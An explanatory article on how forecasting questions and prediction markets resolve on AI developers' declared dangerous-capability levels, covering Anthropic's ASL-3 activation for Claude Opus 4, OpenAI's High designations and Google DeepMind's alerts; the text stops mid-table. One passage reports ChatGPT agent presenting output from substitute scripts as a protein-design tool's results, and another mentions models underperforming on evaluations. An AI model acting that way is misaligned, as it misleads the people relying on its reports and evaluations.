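# Forecasting Questions That Resolve on AI Developers' Declared Capability Levels

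## What is a declared capability level, and why would a forecasting question depend on one?

The developers of the most capable AI models publish policies that set capability levels, each describing a dangerous ability a model might acquire and the precautions it would call for. A developer declares a capability level when it states publicly that a model has reached that level, or that it will treat the model as if it had. Anthropic did this in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both because a model might contribute to biological weapons. Forecasters had been assigning probabilities to such declarations well before then. Exactly what they were predicting depends partly on the forecasting platforms' rules and partly on the developers' own rules.

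### How a forecasting question works

In a forecasting question, forecasters estimate the probability that a specified event will happen by a given date. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, combines their estimates into a community forecast and scores each forecaster when it settles the question. On Manifold, a prediction market, users trade shares in the outcome with play money, and the price serves as the forecast. On both sites, written resolution criteria define what counts as the event happening, and the person or body that applies them is called the resolver.

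A typical example is Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024). The question would resolve yes if OpenAI reported, by the end of 2025, that one of its systems had scored High or above on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk before any mitigations. Forecasting ran from 4 December 2024 to 31 December 2025, and resolution was due the next day. At one stage, nine forecasters had taken part and the community forecast was 40 per cent.

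Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus, and a yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. A question is Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict. It is Annulled when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, because its author left a gap in the criteria or assumed something that turned out to be false. Ambiguous and Annulled questions do not count towards anyone's score. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8 per cent.

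Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who take part accept them as the basis for their score. In its worked example, a forecaster who predicts 80 per cent for all five days of a question that resolves Yes gains 70 points, while one who predicts 20 per cent for four of those days loses 68. Because the score depends on how the question is resolved, a forecaster who correctly foresaw the underlying facts still loses points if they misjudged how the resolver would read an awkwardly worded announcement.

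### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Its capability thresholds describe what a model must be able to do to reach a given level. The developer tests its models against those descriptions, and a model that reaches a level needs stronger protections, usually before customers can use it. Each company sets its own levels. METR (2025), an AI safety non-profit that compared these policies, noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

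The three frameworks that matter most here, in the versions in force in mid-2025, are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Anthropic (2026) has since completely rewritten its policy, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* records two later versions of that company's framework. Google DeepMind calls a threshold a Critical Capability Level. All three companies define their thresholds partly by uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available resources. The thresholds for biological weapons were as follows.

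| Developer | Lower threshold | Baseline for comparison | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3: significant help to people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining and deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources at their 2023 level | CBRN-4: substantial uplift to the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model with tools can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
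| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: significant help to a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, giving a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | No use of generative AI | None |

*AI and Biological Risk*, an essay that forecasts when models will cross such thresholds, pairs High with CBRN-3 and Critical with CBRN-4. This pairing works as a rough comparison but not as resolution criteria, because the baselines differ and the same test result could in principle meet one company's threshold but not another's. A model can also reach Critical by doing the work without human intervention, and CBRN-4 has no equivalent criterion. Anthropic describes CBRN-4 as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

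The wording can vary even within one document. Anthropic's policy summary describes CBRN-3 as help to create or obtain *and* deploy a weapon, but the wording in the appendix of detailed definitions is obtaining, producing *or* deploying. Read literally, the appendix sets a lower bar, because help with a single stage is enough. It also specifies that the imagined attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

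### ASL-3 and CBRN-3

The label forecasters know best from Anthropic's policy is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which refers to a set of safeguards rather than a capability level. A model that reaches the CBRN-3 capability level must have the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by non-state attackers. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 in the same way, but had not yet specified what ASL-4 would contain.

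Capability thresholds and safety levels are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards until October 2024. The older usage survives in *AI and Biological Risk*, which treats the safety levels as capability thresholds, so that an AI is "at ASL-3" once it reaches CBRN-3. Under the 2025 policy, ASL-3 safeguards don't show that a model has reached CBRN-3, for two reasons. First, AI R&D-4, a threshold unrelated to weapons, also triggers the ASL-3 security standard. A model reaches it when it can do everything that a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does. Second, Anthropic may apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model that nobody has found to have the CBRN-3 capability.

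This second possibility comes from how Anthropic assigns the burden of proof. A full round of testing begins when a model is notably more capable than the last one to go through it, which Anthropic defines as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing ability out of a model. Testers use versions without safety training, because refusals could hide what the model knows. They must show that the model is far enough *below* the threshold. If they cannot, the company commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final determination. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that, for a substantial period, it might be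 unable to rule the risk out even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior people at the company, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. The scores inform the finding but don't determine it, and OpenAI describes it as a matter of "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, without the group if necessary. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development. OpenAI had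 not yet specified the safeguards for Critical capability, so its prescribed response was to halt further development.

Google DeepMind's "early warning evaluations" have an alert level that is triggered if a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. An alert therefore starts an assessment of how close the model is to that level, but doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The company also chose its capability levels to be conservative and considers it unclear to what extent reaching one would lead to real-world harm.

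### Capability, belief and act

A forecasting question can be about what a model can do, what its developer believes it can do, or what the developer has publicly said it can do, and the answers may differ. For example, a new model may be able to give a novice significant help with a biological weapon even if nobody has tested whether it can. The people at the company who decide such matters may also conclude that it can before the company publishes a statement about it.

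A model can have a capability without its developer believing so, because tests can miss it. OpenAI treats what any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities finds as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, and its research topics include the possibility that a model performs worse on evaluations than under real conditions.

A developer can believe that a model has reached a capability level without announcing it. Anthropic committed to publishing summaries of its capability reports when it deploys a model, but if it did not release a model publicly, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead. Its leaders could then conclude that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold while every question about an announcement still resolved No.

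A developer can also declare a capability level without believing that the model has reached it. In a confirmed declaration, the developer states that it has concluded that the model meets the threshold. In a precautionary declaration, the developer applies the safeguards because it believes its evidence is too inconclusive to rule the capability out. Anthropic's rule on burden of proof tends to lead to precautionary declarations.

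Manifold users wrote several questions about ASL-3 that mix a system's capability, the developer's belief about it, and the developer's public declaration. *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* has a title about capability, but its criteria depend on a public disclosure by a credible research institution and refer explicitly to Anthropic's levels. Its creator warned, "I will not directly litigate what counts." *When will there first be a credible report* uses the date of the first public report with credible evidence, which its author noted could be later than the date of training. *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* depends on Anthropic disclosing that it has trained a model and found it to qualify, so the disclosure serves as evidence of the company's belief. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* is the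 plainest question about an act, since it required public messaging that made the assertion "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", though its author still defined ASL-3 in the old way, as a kind of system.

In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus distinguishes between forecasting what a source will do, such as when the World Health Organization would announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, and using a source to find the true answer, such as NASA's figures on whether 2021 was the hottest year on record. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless the author specifies otherwise, so an author who wants to forecast the developer's announcement itself has to say so in the question.

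### Why question writers choose the act

Most forecasting questions are meant to resolve on the developer's announcement, because it is public and has a date, which makes it easy to place before or after a deadline. The capability itself has no such date, since it may emerge during training or months later, when somebody finds a better way to prompt the model.

The developer also knows more than any outsider. Its staff can test versions of the model that the public never gets, ones without safety training, and they know what the threshold means in practice. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for CBRN-3, but it keeps a current list of capabilities that would prompt stronger measures. It treats the list as sensitive and shares it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so a resolver who tried to apply CBRN-3 directly would not have it.

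Resolvers also have limited time and expertise. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. In the sample that Bosse and colleagues had an expert check, careful resolution by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, and those questions were designed to be easy to verify. Nobody can establish in 15 minutes whether a model gives novices significant help with pathogens. Metaculus also recommends a test that it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who was shown the future could say definitively whether the criteria came true. With CBRN-3, the clairvoyant would still have to decide what "significantly" means. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual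 or group with authority to settle the matter. Expert members would help with the judgment, but their appointment would not give them access to the developer's unpublished results.

These questions are convenient, but the developer being forecast controls the outcome. It writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets them, and chooses whether, when and in what words to publish. Questions can work well despite such control when the decision itself is what people want to forecast, as with a central bank's interest rate. Readers of a question about ASL-3, however, mostly want to know whether a model is dangerous, and they take the announcement as a stand-in. As one reply to the post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out, the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely they are to differ seriously from the question people wanted answered.

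Metaculus advises against questions that depend on a person or group using particular words, reasoning that people under pressure to make a statement tend to soften it. It makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. Developers define "High" and "ASL-3" themselves and can redefine them, although both appear to fit this exception. Anthropic also lets its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer interpret any unintentional ambiguity in its policy. Developers can also stay silent. To allow for this, Manifold's question on when Anthropic would first train a qualifying system includes a clause that resolves it as not applicable a year after Anthropic announces a policy that prevents disclosure.

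## What exactly have developers declared?

In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said that a model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. Both companies applied the safeguards for that threshold and admitted in the same documents that they were unsure. They gave different reasons and used different verbs, which matters to a resolver who must match the wording against a question.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

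Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" those protections. Anthropic's longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), repeats this and adds that the company might return the model to the ASL-2 baseline if further evaluation showed that to be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which gives test results for both Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, calls the release under ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action".

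Anthropic's positive claims were narrower. It said that it could not rule out the CBRN-3 capability in Opus 4 but had ruled out any need for ASL-4, and that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

Anthropic gave two explanations for activating ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 required it, and they are not fully consistent. The first is that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the weapons-related tests, so Anthropic could not meet the burden of proof that its policy sets for keeping the weaker safeguards. The second is that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the enhanced protections even if nobody had determined that they were necessary. It wanted them working before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. If that plan was firm, Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 for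 Opus 4 almost regardless of the test results, and a forecaster who knew of the plan could have predicted the activation without assessing the model's capabilities.

### The biological tests of Opus 4

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that had it would score higher. A rule-in test can show that a model has the capability, but is much harder to run and usually needs human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for Opus 4. When these failed to rule out the capability being tested, the company could not conclude whether the model had it.

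The closest thing to a direct test of CBRN-3 was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through outside contractors, had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte staff then graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

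The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each give or take 13 points, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7, which was tested in an earlier round that Deloitte re-marked. In its own analysis, Anthropic put the acceptable range at 2.8 times or less and significant additional risk at five times or more. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result close enough to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

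That caution looks reasonable given the size of the groups. If the 13 points represent uncertainty about the control group's average, and the Opus 4 score stays at 63, the uplift could be anything from about 1.7 to about 5.3 times, which includes both of Anthropic's cut-offs. Also, with a control score of 25 per cent, a perfect score from everyone using Claude would have been only a fourfold improvement. The trial could therefore fail to rule out a fivefold improvement, but it could not realistically have shown one, however capable the model was.

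Anthropic's other tests for CBRN-3 gave mixed results:

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two multi-step tasks in acquiring a virus, done by the model as an agent | Above 80% (below 50% rules the capability out) | 83% and 72% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that escapes the screening of orders | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Not achieved |
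| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Four laboratory-skills tests from the LAB-Bench benchmark | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

The first row is the strongest evidence against Opus 4. Its score of 83 per cent, counting the best of five attempts, is above the line at which Anthropic would rule the capability *in*, but its 72 per cent on the other task is not. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the same tasks, which put it in a middle zone that calls for more evaluation, and Anthropic still concluded that it didn't need ASL-3. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, but Anthropic considered the hand marking unreliable. It regarded the virology questions as no longer informative because older models had already outscored the experts.

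Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tried before. These impressions seem to have influenced the decision alongside the scores, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive. The executives who made the determination saw scores from every version tested during training, whereas most of the published figures are for the final model.

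Anthropic's case for activating ASL-3 rested almost entirely on biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and left the nuclear and radiological tests to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic doesn't publish those results. The new filters for dangerous answers covered only biological weapons at first. Even for biology, Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift in a written exercise translates into uplift in a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

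Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It revised the system card in July and September 2025, adding a footnote, fixing the formatting and correcting figures for a coding test, but it kept the words "not yet determined". In the revised card, Anthropic neither confirms that Opus 4 has the capability nor withdraws the safeguards.

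### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made several public statements leading up to its own declaration. It released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in every category. It also wrote that, judging by several of its tests, its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help in making known biological threats, and that it expected models to reach High before long. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, though o3 remained below it. It conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about the route to a weapon.

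On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and works through multi-step tasks for a user. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had decided to "treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain". OpenAI made this decision about the launch even though it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice real help in causing severe biological harm, which the card describes as the company's threshold for High.

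OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp and that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them, and it believed that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold". This suggests more strongly that the capability was present than anything Anthropic wrote about Opus 4, but OpenAI didn't say that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold.

The test results explain the hesitation. On most tests, ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High three months earlier. It did no better than previous models on 350 virology questions. On 108 questions about faults in laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any model but still fell below the median PhD scientist's 42 per cent. (In April OpenAI had reported 43 per cent for one version of o3. It lowered that figure in July after removing more questions whose answers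 the model might have found online.) On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, all the models beat 80 per cent of individual PhD experts, but none matched the experts' consensus.

The clearest gain came in tasks that depend on searching the literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions of this kind. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which accounts for part of the gap. The agent failed a set of hard virology questions that o3 had also failed. In a task that required a protein-design tool, the agent couldn't get the tool to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

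OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns novices, but the experts were most confident about uplift for more experienced people, though they did worry about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

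OpenAI ran a separate study that did use novices and could be mistaken for the counterpart of Anthropic's uplift trial. It hired people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology to take two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous agents, one with search engines alone and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, average scores were 44.7 per cent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On the anthrax quiz, they were 37.8 per cent without it and 36.9 per cent with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found no sign of one, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

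These participants were using the product with its safeguards switched on. A low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge to help them, or that the safeguards stopped it from helping. OpenAI presented the study as reassurance about the safeguards. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its trial because it wanted to measure what the model could do. The quiz therefore isn't evidence against the High designation.

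OpenAI has since repeated the designation many times. In August 2025 it treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". By the summer of 2026 it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) the same way, and that August it did the same for updated versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI had by then used the verb "treat" for over a year. Each new card extends the precaution to another model, but counting the cards would overstate the evidence, because a company that treats one model as High has little reason to treat a more capable successor as anything less.

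### Cybersecurity: from High to Critical

OpenAI followed much the same path in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. OpenAI said the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was "very capable" but still did not reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, covers the first launch that the company treated as High in this domain. It states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough".

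A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI uses three tests as early warning signs, one for each skill it found in very severe past attacks. A model that falls short on any of them is probably below High. OpenAI considers excellent results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High, so without other evidence, passing them supports at most a declaration that OpenAI "cannot rule out" High.

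GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most in simulated networks, where the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end, passing 12 of 15 scenarios where GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 8. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

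OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the operational consistency required for High, and it associates consistency with the CVE-Bench test. OpenAI ran the test's 34 challenges three times each, so the three-point gain amounts to about three attempts out of 102. If the older model fell short on this test, a very small difference in performance separated "does not reach" from "treated as High". The simulated networks provide stronger evidence, although they had little of the active defence that a hardened target would have. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture".

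As in biology, OpenAI extended the High designation in cybersecurity to later models. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with the safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI also treated the GPT-5.6 models as High, but stated that they did not reach Critical.

Later in 2026 the same uncertainty arose one level up, when OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, evidently in GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In an update before the release, OpenAI wrote of preparing to release "a model with this level of cybersecurity capabilities",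 which sounds more definite than its first announcement. Campus Technology's headline, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), was more definite still, but a headline is weak evidence that OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out the capability to finding it.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it formally designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations. An early-warning alert is a weaker signal that a model has reached a CCL.

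In biology, Google DeepMind has used the stronger designation and then withdrawn it. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered the alert for the first CBRN critical capability level (CCL), and the company at first could not rule out that the model had reached the level itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) later stated that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met", but it does not describe that analysis in any detail.

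By then Google DeepMind (2025) had also changed its measure, in a third version of its framework published in September. The first CBRN level now depended on whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, rather than on whether it gave significant help to an actor with few resources. Under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, even though it was significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench. It was thus further from an alert than its predecessor had been, despite being generally stronger. The company kept its mitigations in place as a precaution. Google DeepMind says that the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, but it means that a forecaster can infer very little from the absence of an alert about whether the underlying biological capability rose or fell.

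The cybersecurity alert has been more persistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think both set it off, and each time Google DeepMind confirmed that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro set it off again. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the company's original set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, records the same outcome for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which set off the alert but did not reach the level. In this domain at least, an alert has been a poor predictor of an imminent declaration.

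In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for certain domains to its framework. Anyone writing a question about whether a Gemini model has "reached a capability level" now has to specify which kind of level.

### The declarations sorted by wording

The developers' phrases fall into four groups, from the weakest claim about the model to the strongest.

| Wording | Case | What the developer asserts | What happened afterwards |
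|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning reached | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, cybersecurity | The model is close enough to the level to need watching, but has not reached it | Repeated from model to model |
| Cannot rule out | Claude Opus 4, CBRN-3 | The tests do not show that the model is safely below the threshold | Neither confirmed nor withdrawn in the revised card |
| Cannot rule out | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN | The model may have reached the level | Withdrawn after further analysis |
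| Cannot rule out | GPT-6 Astra, Critical cybersecurity | The model may have reached the threshold | Firmer wording before release |
| Treat as met | ChatGPT agent, biology | The company lacks definitive evidence but will apply the safeguards | Repeated up to GPT-5.6 |
| Treat as met | GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | The model passes every canary test, which does not establish High | Repeated up to GPT-5.6 |
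| Threshold met | No clear case | The model has the capability | – |

"Cannot rule out" describes what a developer knows, and "treat as" describes what it does. Developers usually use the two together, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the distinction matters when a question resolves on only one of them. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 clearly satisfies a question about whether it would apply the safeguards, but not one that requires it to say that the model has the capability. Traders on Manifold later disputed questions that fell between the two.

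The last row has no clear case apart from Anthropic's 2026 determination about automated AI research. The same companies have been willing to say that a model has not reached a level. OpenAI said flatly that o3 and GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High, and Google DeepMind "confirmed" that its models were below their levels. One reason is that tests that can show a model is below a level are cheaper than tests that can show it has reached one. Another is probably that a developer gains little from proving that a model has reached a level. Once it has applied the safeguards as a precaution, proving that they were necessary would take a long and expensive study and would not change how it releases the model.

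Hedges also tend to disappear when people retell a declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High and explained that this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of that. Developers drop their own hedges too. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "assessed" earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold in cybersecurity, although in the GPT-5.6 card it wrote only that it was "treating" the model as High. And in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, a box at the start of the chapter of test results lists the ASL-3 Standard as "required" for the model. The box is defensible given the policy's burden of proof, but in the report published with the card, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the standard was required.

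## How have questions resting on declarations been settled?

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at least five Manifold markets depended on what its announcement meant. Their creators handled it differently. One creator resolved their market Yes the next day, and another was about to do the same but changed their mind. A third, who ran three of the markets, provisionally counted the announcement in two of them but not in the other.

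### The Manifold markets on ASL-3

The Manifold market on whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system by the end of 2025 had the strictest wording, requiring the company to assert this "without hedging". Traders had put the probability at 72 per cent before the announcement. Afterwards, the market's creator quoted Anthropic's sentence about activating the ASL-3 standards and proposed to resolve the market Yes the next morning unless somebody objected.

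A trader objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3, and had said it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The creator replied on Manifold that this seemed to be significant hedging, and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination.

Anthropic made no such determination in 2025, so under the written criteria the market should have resolved No on 1 January 2026, unless Anthropic had made an unhedged claim about another model. It is unclear how the creator finally settled it.

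The phrase "without hedging" favors No. The creator can only have written it to exclude statements that stop short of a claim about the model, and Anthropic explicitly stopped short of one in its disclaimer. There is still some case for Yes, because people commonly call a model that runs under ASL-3 safeguards an ASL-3 model, Anthropic itself once used the label that way, and it said without any hedge that it had activated the safeguards.

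The price after this exchange was 89 per cent, with 36 traders. By then it reflected both the chance that Anthropic would make a clear statement by December and the chance that the creator would accept something less. To agree with that price, a trader who put the chance of a clear statement at 50 per cent would have had to think the creator was 78 per cent likely to resolve Yes without one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.89). Some traders may have believed this, but in a market this small, it is also possible that few bothered to trade on the objection.

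A less visible problem was that the market took its definition of ASL-3 from Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023. Under that policy, a system qualified if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. One trader had argued that the autonomy criterion "isn't that hard" and that a model would probably meet it by 2025. The 2023 warning sign for autonomy was passing half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. By May 2025 the corresponding threshold was AI R&D-4, which was far more demanding. A trader who bought Yes because of the autonomy criterion could have been right that a model would meet it and still have lost, because Anthropic no longer used that criterion to decide whether a model was ASL-3.

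Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* used the same 2023 definition but gave its creator, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, much more discretion. He would resolve it Yes if he judged that a released model met the definition. He promised to give Anthropic's statements and general opinion a lot of weight, but reserved the right to disagree with them. The market resolved Yes on 23 May, the day after Anthropic released Opus 4.

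Two traders disagreed. One had thought the market was about whether a released model had ASL-3 capabilities, and pointed out that this was different from being subject to ASL-3 safety measures. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, replied that if Anthropic has to deploy the ASL-3 precautions, "that makes it ASL-3", because this is how actual danger works.

That answer has some merit because the 2023 definition is about risk, and a model can increase risk in the sense that matters for a decision even if nobody knows whether it has the dangerous ability. Drivers reasonably call a bridge dangerous if engineers cannot show that it will hold. But Anthropic bears the burden of proof, so on Mowshowitz's reading a model could become ASL-3 merely because its tests were too poor to rule the capability out. He had also told a trader that he would wait for Anthropic's judgement if the answer wasn't obvious,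 and Anthropic had just said that it had not reached one. His criteria allowed him to resolve to a percentage in cases of genuine uncertainty, though he had set a high bar for doing so. Traders knew from the start that they were betting on his judgement, so the resolution was within the rules, but it is little evidence of whether Opus 4 had the capability.

The creator with three markets had to decide in each whether Anthropic's provisional finding on Opus 4 counted. In the market on when the first ASL-3 system finished training, the creator told traders on Manifold that the announcement would count unless Anthropic re-evaluated Opus 4 as ASL-2 within six months. In the version limited to systems trained by Anthropic, the creator wrote on Manifold that Opus 4 would decide the outcome, but only after a wait of about three months in case Anthropic reversed the finding.

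By contrast, the announcement did not immediately resolve Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, a market on whether the system would qualify because of misuse risks rather than autonomy risks. The market at one point stood at 90 per cent. When a trader asked whether the announcement resolved it, the creator replied that this was "a bit dicey, but I think not yet", and quoted Anthropic's disclaimer. Yet this market and the one on Anthropic's first ASL-3 training date contain the same requirement, a clear public disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and found it to qualify. There was also little doubt that the reason was misuse.

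A rule that the creator had added to the misuse market three weeks earlier may explain the difference. Anthropic had restructured its policy, so its thresholds no longer matched the 2023 distinction between misuse and autonomy. The creator therefore updated the criteria to require that Anthropic *claim to have passed* its CBRN threshold before its thresholds for AI research or software engineering. Anthropic then declined to claim that Opus 4 had passed the CBRN threshold.

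The outcomes depended on how each market's creator treated continued silence from Anthropic. The market on an unhedged announcement required a confirmation, so silence pointed to No. The market on the first ASL-3 system required only that Anthropic not retract its provisional finding. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor retracted that finding by November 2025, when the market resolved on the basis that Opus 4 qualified.

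### OpenAI's revised scorecard

A developer can also change the scale while a question is open, as OpenAI did with a question in the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 respondents submitted forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

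Four of the questions used the scorecard from OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, and the survey used the pre-mitigation ratings. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a model at least one level above the current rating by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Organisers' position in May 2025 | Settlement at the end of the year |
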